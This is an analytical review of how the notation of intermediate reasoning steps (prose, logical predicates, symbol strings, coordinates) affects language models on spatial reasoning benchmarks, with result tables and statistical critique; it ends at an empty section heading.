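# Words, logical form or symbols: how the notation of intermediate steps affects language models on spatial reasoning

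## The spatial questions and the ways of writing the steps

Spatial reasoning over text is a natural language processing task in which a program reads a short description of where some objects are and answers a question about how two of them lie relative to each other. Large language models, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, often do better on such questions if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers have tried writing these steps as ordinary sentences, logical formulas, short strings of symbols and coordinates. They disagree about which notation helps most and whether the notation itself causes the improvement.

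Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort spatial tasks by whether they use discrete relations such as "next to" or exact measurements, and by whether the scene stays fixed or the reader has to imagine it changing. The number of facts a reader must combine makes these questions hard, though they look undemanding under this scheme because nothing moves and the texts use relation words without distances.

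Take this story:

> R is to the right of Q. S is above R. T is to the left of S. Where is T relative to Q?

No sentence mentions both T and Q. A reader can start at Q, step right to R, up to S and left to T, and finish directly above Q. Each stated relation that the reader has to use is a hop, so this is a three-hop question. Composition is joining two stated relations into one that the text leaves out, such as "S is up and to the right of Q". Even a single hop can require reversing a stated relation. In an example from *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024), the story places J to the upper right of B and the question is where B is relative to J, so the answer is lower left.

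### What "to the right of" has to mean

"Directly above" is the correct answer only if each relation word means one step of the same length in exactly that direction. StepGame, the most common benchmark for these questions, has this assumption built in. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) describes each of the eight directions on StepGame's grid as having its own fixed angle and distance.

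Without the assumption, less follows from the story. If "right" and "left" fix a direction but no length, T is still higher than Q but could lie to either side. If "above" also allows some sideways offset, as it does in everyday speech, and "right" allows some vertical offset, nothing follows about where T is relative to Q.

Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *SpaRC and SpaRP*, make the same point about the benchmarks with a shorter story, in which A is left of B and B is above C. Under StepGame's rules, A is above and to the left of C. Under the rules of SpaRTUN, another benchmark, the story does not determine any direction between A and C. They consider both conclusions equally valid. A model that understands the facts can therefore lose marks for applying the wrong convention, so a fair prompt has to make the convention clear.

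### Four notations for the same steps

One way to convey the convention is by example. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples, or demonstrations, before the new question, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. A demonstration may contain only a story, a question and an answer. If it also contains a rationale, the written steps between question and answer, the model will usually write its own rationale in the same notation before it answers. Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Training for Spatial Reasoning over Natural Language*, wrote the rationales for their prompts in English and then converted them into logical form, both by hand.

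Here are the steps for the story about Q, R, S and T in four notations.

| Chain of thought (CoT) | Logical representation (LR) | Chain of symbols (CoS) | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is to the right of Q. | Right(R, Q) | R > Q | Q = (0, 0), so R = (0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 0) |
| S is above R, so S is up and to the right of Q. | Above(S, R) ∧ Right(R, Q) ⇒ UpperRight(S, Q) | S ↑ R, so S ↑, > Q | S = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) |
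| T is to the left of S, so T is directly above Q. | Left(T, S) ∧ UpperRight(S, Q) ⇒ Above(T, Q) | T < S, so T ↑ Q | T = (1, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1) |

In chain of thought, the rationale consists of ordinary sentences. A logical representation expresses each fact as a first-order predicate, which is a relation name followed by its arguments in order. The order matters because Right(Q, R) is the opposite of Right(R, Q). Chain of symbols replaces the spatial words with marks such as < for "left of" and ↑ for "above", and reduces each object to its attributes. Premsri and Kordjamshidi give the example of a large red square to the left of a small green one. Its logical representation is Left(large red square, small green square), and its chain of symbols is (large, red, square) < (small, green, square).

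The coordinate version follows the format that Li and colleagues put in their prompts. The start object goes at (0, 0), every relation has an offset, and the model adds one offset per relation. With p for position, the calculation is

p(T) − p(Q) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (0, 1).

The answer depends only on the signs of the two numbers. If the horizontal number is zero and the vertical number is positive, the answer is "above". Each number can be negative, zero or positive, so there are nine possible outcomes, including (0, 0), where the objects are in the same place.

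Coordinates are one kind of layout, a representation that gives every object a position. The other common kind is a grid drawn in text:

```
T  S
Q  R
```

Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, use both coordinates and grids. To get coordinates, they turn each relation into equations, so that "A is left of B" becomes x_A + 1 = x_B and y_A = y_B, and a program finds positions that satisfy all the equations. They also test a pruned grid, which keeps only the objects that matter for the question. For this story, the pruned grid might show only T above Q, which gives the answer. They also use relational triples, which list each extracted fact as object, relation, object, such as (R, right, Q), and derive nothing from it.

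The columns of the table differ in what they record as well as in notation. In the last step, the first three go from "upper right" and "left" to "above", which is correct only because S is exactly one step to the right of Q. Suppose an object P is one step to the left of Q. S is also to the upper right of P, and T is still to the left of S, but T is to the upper right of P rather than directly above it. The same two relations lead to different answers because "upper right" does not record distance. Any notation can include the distance, for example by adding "two steps to the right", but coordinates always include it.

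### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions, which differ in who wrote the text, which relations it uses and how many hops a question needs.

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) generates its stories with a program that builds a chain of objects, each named with a single letter, and picks one of eight directions at random for each neighbouring pair. The program turns each relation into a sentence with a template and then shuffles the sentences. The researchers collected the templates from crowd workers, asking for new phrasings until they got no more, so the wording varies a good deal. Some sentences use compass points, and others put one object at the centre of a clock face and another at two o'clock. Li and colleagues later found faults in 14 of 214 templates. The test stories come in a clean version, which contains only the chain, and a noisy version,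 which adds sentences that don't affect the answer.

There are nine possible answers: the eight directions and "overlap", which is correct when the steps cancel out. Guessing uniformly at random is therefore right 11.1 percent of the time. Weak systems can score about this low. The Relation Network, an older neural network that Shi and colleagues trained on stories of up to five relations, scored between 11.1 and 11.5 percent on stories of six to ten. For stories with one relation, random guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time, because a single step cannot cancel out and only the eight directions are possible.

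StepGame's hop counts run from 1 to 10. The count is the number of relations in the chain, but the question concerns two objects that the program picks from the chain at random, so the answer may take fewer hops than the label indicates. In a chain of ten relations and eleven objects, a random pair is four links apart on average, and only one pair in 55 spans all ten. Li and colleagues note that a single sentence sometimes joins the two objects directly. Published scores for "ten hops" are best read as scores on ten-relation stories, where part of the difficulty is finding the few relevant sentences.

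For *SPARTQA*, Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2021) had two student volunteers write SpartQA-Human. The students described images of three blocks with coloured shapes inside, using their own words and leaving some facts out on purpose so that the questions would need more inference. Each story and its 8 to 16 questions took them 45 to 60 minutes. The answer to some questions is a relation, a block or an object, but the prompting comparisons mostly use the yes/no type. One such question is whether all the rectangles in a story are above a white triangle. To answer it, a reader has to find every rectangle, note which block each is in, and work out how the blocks are positioned relative to one another.

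The original yes/no questions also allow "do not know", which is correct when the text leaves the matter open, so a uniform random guess is right one time in three. Premsri and Kordjamshidi's prompts allow only yes and no, so random guessing is right half the time. A better baseline is always giving the most common answer, which scores 53.6 percent on the 143 yes/no test questions, according to *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2022). People score about 91 percent. With only 143 questions, the 95 percent margin of error at an accuracy of 60 percent is about eight points either way. The margin is somewhat smaller when two notations are compared on the same questions, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence that one is better.

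SpaRTUN, which Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi introduced in the same 2022 paper, is also generated by a program, and it covers more kinds of relation than StepGame. Besides directions (including in front and behind), it has near and far, and containment and contact relations such as "inside", "covers" and "touching". A grid of equal steps does not capture how these relations combine. For example, an object inside a box lies in the same direction as the box from everything outside it, so if box two is west of box three and a watermelon is inside box three, then box two is west of the watermelon. A rule-based program works out the correct answers. Questions in Rajpal and colleagues' version of the data need up to seven hops.

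A model that always answers yes would get 54 percent of SpaRTUN's yes/no questions right. The other questions ask which of fifteen relations hold between two objects, and an answer might be "left, below, far". Rajpal and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the whole set matches. The chance of guessing the set is close to zero, though no single figure describes it well because many combinations, such as left and right together, are impossible.

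ReSQ is the set closest to ordinary language. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi started from existing human descriptions of real photographs and had three undergraduates write yes/no questions about them, 210 hours of work in all. In one description, a grey car is parked in front of a grey house that has plants on its balcony. The questions are whether the plants are in front of the car (no) and whether they are in the house (yes). The text never places the plants relative to the car. A reader has to know that a balcony belongs to its house and accept a loose sense of "in".

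Premsri and Kordjamshidi report that 12.3 percent of ReSQ's 610 test questions need one hop and 23.9 percent need two, the most that the annotators assigned. The remaining questions, nearly two thirds, have no hop count because their depth was hard to determine and they tend to rest on common sense. Yes and no answers are equally frequent, so guessing gets 50 percent. Two students answered 100 of the questions with about 90 percent accuracy. That figure may be slightly high because one of them had helped to write the questions, but it also suggests that roughly one question in ten is ambiguous or mislabelled, and changing the notation will not fix those.

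Kordjamshidi's group at Michigan State University built three of these four benchmarks and also ran several of the comparisons between notations. Much of the evidence therefore reflects one group's view of what a spatial question looks like.

### Four positions

Advocates of chain of thought hold that models reason best in ordinary sentences, because most of what they learned about space in training was written that way. Advocates of condensed symbols, whose test material includes Brick World, a set of puzzles about stacked bricks, hold that short strings keep the spatial facts and leave out distracting words. Others would have the model only translate the text into logical form and leave the deduction to a solver, a conventional program that derives answers from formal facts and rules. Those who favour layouts want every object to be given a position first, so that the model can read the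 relation off coordinates or a grid instead of tracking it from sentence to sentence.

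## The case for steps written in words

Advocates of chain of thought expect models to make fewer mistakes when the steps resemble their training text, which has many phrases like "to the left of" and far fewer uses of < to mean that one object is to the left of another.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, found a small sign of this when they had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, turn StepGame sentences into predicates. One sentence says that A "is there" and that B is at the 5 position of a clock face. GPT-3 tended to do better when the prompt asked for down_right(B, A) than for top_left(A, B). The two predicates state the same fact, but the first follows the sentence more closely. The paper gives no figures for the difference, so it is only a hint.

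Another argument for words is that they can express inferences that usually hold but not always. In one ReSQ story, a group of tourists is visiting a school, the children are sitting at their desks and six of the tourists are standing behind them. The question is whether the tourists are in the school, which no sentence states. A model reasoning in words can write "the tourists are standing behind children at their desks, so they are in the school". A rationale in predicates could include Visit(tourists, school), but it would then need a rule that people visiting a school are usually inside it, and an ordinary first-order rule cannot express "usually". Premsri and Kordjamshidi ran CoT on ReSQ but left out LR and CoS, because they found it hard to extract logical representations from such realistic text.

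Rizvi and colleagues had a symbolic reasoner work out the steps for SpaRTUN and StepGame questions, turned those steps into sentences and trained models on the sentences. The models' F1 scores, which combine how many of their answers are right with how many of the right answers they find, were 7 to 32 points higher than those of models without the training. This shows that sentences are a workable format for spatial steps, but not whether symbols would have worked as well.

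### One experiment with three notations

The most direct test of words against symbols is a side experiment in *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language*, which Premsri and Kordjamshidi published in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They mainly studied whether small models benefit from training on spatial rules, and they prompted larger models for comparison.

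The researchers drew four questions at random from the training data, two with the answer yes and two with the answer no. The few-shot prompt leaves out the rationales. The handwritten CoT rationales apply rules such as "if x is above y, then y is below x", and the researchers rewrote them as predicates for LR. For CoS, they followed *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting Elicits Planning in Large Langauge Models* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) by replacing the spatial phrases in the CoT rationales with arbitrary symbols and deleting everything else except the objects. All four prompts use the same stories, questions and answers, and only the steps are meant to differ.

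OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answered yes/no questions from two versions of SpartQA-Human. Version 1 is the original set, and Version 2 is a newer set that the researchers and a paid undergraduate wrote by the same method, aiming for more varied wording and questions.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi report test sets of 143 and 112 questions. All their scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, so the table can give counts. For example, the 65.73 percent they report for GPT-3.5 with CoT on version 1 is 94 correct answers out of 143.

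| Prompt | GPT-3.5, version 1 (of 143) | GPT-3.5, version 2 (of 112) | Llama-3-8B, version 1 (of 143) | Llama-3-8B, version 2 (of 112) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no rationale | 89 (62.2%) | 66 (58.9%) | 90 (62.9%) | 68 (60.7%) |
| CoT | 94 (65.7%) | 80 (71.4%) | 97 (67.8%) | 79 (70.5%) |
| LR | 92 (64.3%) | 67 (59.8%) | 86 (60.1%) | 81 (72.3%) |
| CoS | 86 (60.1%) | 72 (64.3%) | 96 (67.1%) | 69 (61.6%) |

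Premsri and Kordjamshidi conclude that CoT was the most effective prompt for both models, and the counts mostly support this. CoT beats CoS in all four columns and LR in three. The exception is Llama-3-8B on version 2, which answered two more questions correctly with LR than with CoT.

They also write that LR outperformed CoS, but the counts do not support this. LR is ahead for GPT-3.5 on version 1 and Llama-3-8B on version 2, and CoS is ahead in the other two columns. Across all four columns, LR has 326 correct answers and CoS has 323.

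CoT beat few-shot prompting without steps in every column, by 5 to 14 questions, but symbolic steps sometimes did worse than no steps. On version 1, GPT-3.5 got 86 questions right with CoS and 89 with few-shot prompting, while Llama-3-8B got 86 right with LR and 90 with few-shot prompting.

The rationales in the printed prompts differ in content as well as notation, which is a problem for the comparison. The first question is whether a medium red triangle is below the red square in block B. The CoT rationale links the two through a small green square, which is below the red square and above the triangle. The LR rationale is a single predicate stating the conclusion, so it gives the model no derivation to imitate. The CoS rationale for the same question puts the triangle below a "small red square", which is not in the story. In the fourth demonstration, which is about large blue things, the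 steps in the CoS rationale are about a large yellow triangle, but its conclusion is about the blue things.

These slips probably hurt the symbolic prompts, so part of CoT's lead may come from better-written demonstrations. But LR still came first in one column, so the slips did not always decide the result.

### What a lead of two questions is worth

GPT-3.5's lead with CoT over LR on version 1 is 94 correct answers against 92. Whether to take such a lead seriously depends on how much the scores would move if the researchers had happened to write a different 143 questions of the same kind. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a model that gets a proportion p of n questions right, it is

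√(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 65% on 143 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or about 5.7 points. The lead of two questions is 1.4 points, about a quarter of that standard error, and statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

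The widest gap between CoT and a symbolic prompt is 13 questions, between CoT and LR for GPT-3.5 on version 2. This is 11.6 points with a standard error of 6.3, or 1.8 standard errors. By the same calculation, none of the eight gaps between CoT and a symbolic notation reaches two standard errors.

The calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions, but the prompts faced the same ones. A question that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, does not help to tell them apart. Suppose CoT alone is right on b questions and LR alone is right on c. The lead is then b − c, and the lead divided by its standard error is approximately

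(b − c) / √(b + c).

This is the idea behind McNemar's test, the standard way to compare two sets of right and wrong answers to the same questions. The published percentages give b − c but not b + c. The lead of 13 could come from 13 questions that only CoT got right and none that only LR got right, which would be 3.6 standard errors and very strong evidence. It could also come from 45 and 32 such questions, which would be 1.5 standard errors. The lead passes two standard errors only if b + c is 42 or less.

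Rajpal and colleagues (2026) publish counts of this kind for models that answered 250 StepGame questions once from the text and once from a grid. GPT-5.1 got exactly one of its two answers right on 71 questions (28 percent), and LLaMA3.1-70B on 114 (46 percent). If GPT-3.5's CoT and LR answers differed in correctness at the lower rate, b + c would be about 32 and the lead of 13 would be 2.3 standard errors. At the higher rate, it would be 1.8. Whether the largest gap in the experiment is statistically significant therefore depends on the paired answers.

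Across the four columns, CoT gets 350 of 510 answers correct, against 326 for LR, 323 for CoS and 313 for few-shot prompting. If the methods' results are treated as separate samples, CoT leads few-shot prompting by 2.4 standard errors, CoS by 1.8 and LR by 1.6. These figures are rough because the 510 answers come from two models answering the same 255 questions. They also leave out error from the choice of demonstrations, which more test questions would not remove. All the results rest on one set of four demonstrations, and a different random draw might have favoured another notation. The experiment gives fair evidence that steps in words are better than no steps, and weaker evidence that they are better than steps in symbols.

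### Splitting the description first

Premsri and Kordjamshidi also tried making the words simpler. Because the SpartQA-Human stories are long and tangled, they had the model rewrite each story as a list of short statements, one fact per line, before it answered the question. They call this step-by-step prompting. In their example, a story of eight sentences becomes 17 lines. A phrase such as "the circle is above the big square which is above the medium square" becomes two lines, each naming the block that its objects are in.

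They report the effect for version 1 only. In the table, zero-shot means a prompt without any demonstrations.

| Model and prompt | Original story (of 143) | Split story (of 143) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 83 | 91 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 89 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5, CoT | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5, LR | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5, CoS | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 111 | 112 |

Splitting the stories raised the scores of every prompt that works in words and lowered the scores of both symbolic prompts. With split stories, CoT gets 12 more questions right than LR and 13 more than CoS, and both symbolic prompts score well below few-shot prompting. Like symbolic notation, splitting isolates each fact and drops the connecting words. That could explain why symbols don't help after splitting, but not why they would do harm.

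The changes may be noise, since the largest, a gain of eight questions for GPT-3.5 without demonstrations, is only about one standard error. Even so, the result helps the case for CoT because it suggests that some of the difficulty lies in how a story combines its facts, and that a model can separate them in ordinary language.

### Where the gains run out

CoT made almost no difference on ReSQ, where it should help most because the questions rest on loose descriptions and common sense. GPT-3.5 answered 428 of the 610 questions correctly with few-shot prompting and 430 with CoT. Llama-3-8B's correct answers fell from 442 to 434 with CoT.

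With CoT, Llama-3-8B did worse on the questions that should have suited CoT. It dropped from 278 correct answers to 261 on the 389 questions without a hop count, which lean most on common sense, but rose from 102 to 111 on the 146 questions that need two hops. Either change could be due to chance, but the pattern does not support the argument that sentences help because they can express common-sense relations. A model can use common-sense knowledge about schools and balconies without writing it down, and writing it down may lead the model to change a correct first guess.

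A model can also be given the right words and use them badly. One ReSQ description mentions a light brown house with red rooftiles, and the question is whether the house is below the rooftiles. Rajpal and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered no when it worked from the text. It treated the house and its tiles as one object, so it never compared their positions.

On StepGame, CoT's gain shrinks as the stories get longer. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on the noisy stories, using only the first 100 test questions for each story length to save money.

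| Relations in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, no rationale | 55 | 37 | 25 | 30 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 34 | 31 |
| CoT | 61 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 27 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 25 |

For chains of one to five relations, CoT is ahead at every length, with 206 correct answers in total out of 500 against 179. For six to ten relations it is behind, with 121 against 137. Neither gap reaches two standard errors, but the change from a lead of 27 to a deficit of 16 is about 2.1 standard errors, so CoT's advantage probably does fade on longer chains.

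Yang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish ten steps correctly only 35 percent of the time. The model also has more text to search, because the noisy stories grow from four sentences for a chain of one relation to about 20 for a chain of ten.

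Some of the errors come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Among the same 1,000 questions, Yang and colleagues checked by hand every case where their solver-based system disagreed with the official answer, and found 107 wrong labels. In one, J is to the right of Y, the question asks where Y is relative to J, and the official answer is "right" instead of "left". A flawless reasoner would therefore score about 89 percent. The wrong labels lower the scores of both prompts, but they do not explain why CoT falls behind on longer chains.

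The same researchers tested GPT-3 on bAbI, an older collection of 20 simple question-answering tasks, with 1,000 questions for each. CoT raised accuracy from 66.0 to 70.8 percent on the task about relative positions, and from 21.0 to 28.7 percent on the task about finding a path between rooms. These gains are unlikely to be due to chance at that sample size, but CoT helped much more on basic deduction, where it raised accuracy from 57.0 to 95.0 percent.

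All of these results come from older models. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and the text-davinci-003 version, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B followed between 2022 and 2024. None of them was a reasoning model, the kind that writes out long reasoning before it answers without being prompted to. In Premsri and Kordjamshidi's experiment, changing the model could matter more than changing the notation. GPT-4 got 111 of the 143 version 1 questions right without any demonstrations, 14 more than the best score that either smaller model reached with CoT. But on version 2 it got 77 of 112 right, slightly fewer than both smaller models with CoT.

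Newer models do better on plain text but still lose accuracy as chains grow. On ReSQ, Rajpal and colleagues report text-only scores of 80.3 percent for Qwen3-32B and 82.6 percent for GPT-5.1, about ten points above the best results from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. On StepGame, GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to "none" fell from 99 percent on one-relation stories to 58 percent on ten-relation ones. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, but without the running coordinates that Li and colleagues put into their CoT prompts, fell from 94.2 to 49.8 percent.

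## The case for condensed symbols

Advocates of condensed symbols think that the extra words in a sentence make language models less accurate. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Relationships in Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that irrelevant context distracts language models, and they argue that prose adds more of it at every step. If a model writes that brick D has to go first because it is on top of brick C, only the two bricks and the relation between them matter, and a symbol between two letters can record these without the other words. Hu, Lu and colleagues also expect short steps to be cheaper to run and easier for a person to check.

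CoS keeps redundant text only out of the steps that the model writes and then builds on. The model still has to read that text in the story and the question, which stay in ordinary words.

### From sentences to symbols

The researchers make each demonstration in three steps. First, they ask the model a question without demonstrations, tell it to think step by step, and keep the chain of thought it writes. Next, they correct any mistakes by hand. Finally, they reduce the chain to only objects and arbitrary symbols, a substitution that Premsri and Kordjamshidi later copied.

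One problem in Hu and colleagues' paper describes a stack of six bricks and asks how to get brick F if a brick can only be taken once nothing is on top of it. F is on top of C, C is on B, E is on A, D is on F, and A is on D. The problem also gives the bricks' colours, which don't affect the answer. The demonstration uses // for "is on top of" and turns the five facts into pairs, ordered so that each pair begins with the brick that ended the one before: E//A, A//D, D//F, F//C, C//B. It then joins the pairs into one string, E//A//D//F//C//B, which shows the whole stack from top to bottom. The answer is every brick from the left end up to and including F, taken in that order: E, A, D, F.

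The demonstrations written in sentences give the order of the whole stack at once, sometimes wrongly, and then describe the removals one by one, so the two prompts differ in more than notation.

### Brick World

Hu and colleagues wrote a program to generate 4,000 such problems, which they call Brick World. In the 1D version, the bricks form a single stack. The 2D version adds a second relation, "in front of". Each version has four settings with 500 problems each:

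- With no shuffling, the letters run alphabetically from the bottom of the stack to the top, and the sentences follow the same order.
- With shuffled descriptions, the letters stay alphabetical but the sentences come in random order.
- With shuffled labels, the letters are random but the sentences still run from bottom to top.
- With both shuffled, neither the letters nor the sentences follow the stack.

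The researchers score an answer as accurate only if it achieves the goal. They also calculate precision and recall, based on how much of the sequence is correct and in the right order. If the correct answer is bricks E, A, D, F and the model answers E, A, F, its precision is 3/3 because every brick it listed is correct and in order, its recall is 3/4 because it missed one brick, and its accuracy is zero.

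The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. The zero-shot CoT prompt only adds an instruction to think step by step. The other two prompts each have five demonstrations, and the researchers ran both prompts with three different sets of demonstrations. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those sets.

| Setting | Zero-shot CoT | CoT | CoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D, no shuffling | 61.0 | 81.0 ± 11.0 | 96.6 ± 1.9 |
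| 1D, shuffled descriptions | 60.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 | 95.9 ± 1.2 |
| 1D, shuffled labels | 31.8 | 75.1 ± 10.1 | 92.6 ± 2.0 |
| 1D, both shuffled | 28.2 | 43.0 ± 4.4 | 69.7 ± 5.1 |
| 2D, no shuffling | 32.7 | 25.0 ± 15.6 | 60.7 ± 1.9 |
| 2D, shuffled descriptions | 14.8 | 21.5 ± 8.2 | 33.7 ± 3.2 |
| 2D, shuffled labels | 13.0 | 21.8 ± 2.3 | 23.5 ± 5.0 |
| 2D, both shuffled | 9.8 | 14.9 ± 3.4 | 28.9 ± 2.3 |

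The abstract says that CoS clearly surpasses CoT and then reports a gain of up to 60.8 points, from 31.8 to 92.6 percent. That gain is over the zero-shot score in the 1D setting with shuffled labels. CoT with demonstrations reached 75.1 percent, so 43.3 of the 60.8 points came from adding demonstrations in sentences and 17.5 from switching to symbols. The switch to symbols is still a large improvement, cutting the share of wrong answers from 24.9 to 7.4 percent.

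CoS has the higher average in all eight settings. The three demonstration sets make it possible to judge how much of the lead depends on the choice of examples, which was not possible in Premsri and Kordjamshidi's comparison because it used a single set. The standard error of an average over three sets is the standard deviation divided by √3. The lead of 26.7 points in 1D with both shuffled is about seven standard errors, while the lead of 1.7 points in 2D with shuffled labels is half of one, effectively a tie. The other six leads are between 2.4 and 5.9 standard errors. Those at the lower end are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

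CoT's accuracy also varied more with the choice of demonstrations in six of the eight settings. In 2D without shuffling, its standard deviation was 15.6 points and its average was below the zero-shot score.

### How much spatial reasoning the bricks require

Three of the four 1D settings allow a shortcut. If the letters are in the same order as the stack, a model can get the answer by reciting the alphabet backwards from the last letter to the target. If only the sentences are in that order, it can read the story backwards. The model has to link the stated relations into a chain only when both are shuffled.

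GPT-3.5 may well have used alphabetical order as a shortcut. Without demonstrations, it scored 61.0 percent with no shuffling and 60.4 percent when only the sentences were out of order, but 31.8 percent when the letters were out of order. CoS scored above 92 percent in all three settings with a shortcut and 69.7 percent in the setting without one. That setting is the best test of composition, and CoS's lead over CoT is larger there than in any other 1D setting.

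The 2D version is hard for a different reason. A brick can be taken even if another is in front of it, so the new relation is a distraction. In one demonstration, a row of three bricks has a tall stack on the front one and nothing on the back one, and the correct way to get the back brick is to take it directly. CoS had a smaller average lead in 2D (15.9 points) than in 1D (21.1 points), although it might be expected to do especially well in 2D if its strength is removing distractions. The symbolic demonstrations also write out every stack, including those that don't matter.

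Another reason the format may suit 1D better is that a single string can represent a single stack, with the bricks in the same order. A 2D scene needs several strings, such as H//R//P//D//B//J//C for a stack and M->K->H for a row, and the model has to work out how they connect.

Hu and colleagues also tested text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 version that Yang and colleagues used, on the 1D problems. CoS beat CoT by an average of 10 points, and its lead ranged from 1.0 points with no shuffling to 19.6 with shuffled descriptions. On a Chinese translation of the problems with both shuffled, GPT-3.5 scored 22.9 percent with CoT and 39.1 percent with CoS.

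The first version of *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting Elicits Planning in Large Langauge Models* includes a test in which parts of the descriptions were deleted, to imitate a vision system that overlooks some objects. The test measured only precision and recall. Precision was 4 to 10.5 points higher with CoS than with CoT in all four settings, and recall was higher in three. In the fourth, shuffled labels, recall was 77.5 percent with CoS and 77.9 percent with CoT.

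### Moving boxes and finding a route

Hu and colleagues built two more tasks. One, the box-moving task, has 1,000 stories about three boxes that hold objects of various sizes, shapes and colours. The model has to list the moves that would bring, for example, all the black objects into the left box. CoS writes an object as (large, round, black), where CoT writes "one large round in black". The task requires searching lists and remembering which box each object is in, but not combining relations.

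The navigation task has 500 stories, each with seven to ten landmarks joined by roads of 100 or 200 metres. The model has to find the route to the nearest landmark of a given type. In one demonstration, the routes from bank A to two stores are 600 and 700 metres long. CoS separates the landmarks on a route with slashes, and both prompts add up the distances in numerals. As in StepGame, the model has to follow a chain of links, but the roads have no directions.

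| Task and model | Zero-shot CoT | CoT | CoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-moving, GPT-3.5 | 18.6 | 63.9 ± 1.7 | 68.4 ± 2.3 |
| Box-moving, text-davinci-003 | 42.0 | 74.2 ± 5.1 | 74.9 ± 3.4 |
| Navigation, GPT-3.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 ± 2.8 | 64.1 ± 3.8 |
| Navigation, text-davinci-003 | 32.5 | 65.6 ± 2.3 | 69.4 ± 4.4 |

GPT-3.5's gain of 10.5 points on navigation is nearly four standard errors. The two gains for text-davinci-003 are within the range of chance.

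The box-moving figures differ between versions of the paper. In the 2023 table, CoS also has higher precision than CoT for GPT-3.5 (71.2 against 62.6 percent) and higher recall (82.9 against 80.4). In the table published in 2024, CoS is behind CoT on both measures, although the text puts it ahead. The 2024 row for CoT repeats figures that appear in a different place in an earlier version, so a copying error seems likely and the 2023 figures are probably more reliable. Even in the 2023 version, several accuracies in the text differ from the tables by two or three points.

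### A test on an existing benchmark

The inventors of CoS designed the tasks discussed so far. They also tested it on SpaRTUN, which involves many more kinds of relation, giving the model five demonstrations in each notation. GPT-3.5 scored 47.1 percent with CoT and 49.4 percent with CoS, while GPT-4 scored 69.8 percent with CoT and 72.6 percent with CoS.

Hu and colleagues report no standard deviations for these gains of 2.3 and 2.8 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, GPT-3.5's gain would need about 3,800 questions to reach two standard errors. A program generates SpaRTUN's questions, but Hu and colleagues describe them as human-annotated and so present the result as evidence that CoS works in realistic situations. On SpartQA-Human, which people wrote, Premsri and Kordjamshidi found that CoS scored lower than CoT with both of their models.

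A task with more spatial relations also needs more symbols. The published demonstrations for SpartQA, whose stories are similar, use symbols such as ∞↓ for "far below" and => for "touching the right edge", and the model has to infer their meanings from the examples. The steps are also less condensed than the brick strings because they keep linking phrases such as "based on the provided information". They often omit the relation "near".

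Rajpal and colleagues retested CoS on SpaRTUN in 2026 with newer models. They compared it with answering directly from the text, without any prescribed notation for the steps, so the results show whether CoS helps but not whether it beats CoT. With CoS, LLaMA3.1-70B improved from 55.8 to 59.6 percent overall, and from 32.5 to 40.3 percent on the harder questions, which ask for every relation between two objects. Qwen3-32B fell from 48.8 to 43.9 percent on those questions, and GPT-5.1 fell from 63.7 to 59.4 percent. GPT-5.1's overall score still rose from 70.0 to 71.2 percent because it did better on the yes/no questions.

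### Shorter steps

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and companies usually charge for access by the token. Hu and colleagues counted the tokens in the intermediate steps of their demonstrations. The last column below shows GPT-3.5's average gain in accuracy with CoS instead of CoT, across the four settings for each version of Brick World.

| Task | Tokens, CoT | Tokens, CoS | Reduction | Gain in accuracy (points) |
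|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick World 1D | 407 | 139 | 66% | 21.1 |
| Navigation | 390 | 239 | 39% | 10.5 |
| Brick World 2D | 546 | 341 | 38% | 15.9 |
| Box-moving | 653 | 534 | 18% | 4.5 |
| SpaRTUN | 198 | 167 | 16% | 2.3 |

The reduction for the whole prompt is smaller because both prompts contain the same stories and questions. For box-moving, the researchers say CoS cuts the steps by nearly half, but their counts show a reduction of 18 percent.

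Accuracy improved most on the tasks where the steps shrank most, which fits the argument about redundancy. But this is weak support, because there are only five tasks and the ones with the largest reductions also have the simplest relations. The relation in a stack of bricks needs only one symbol, which is short and easy to learn from five examples.

### Symbols around the sentences

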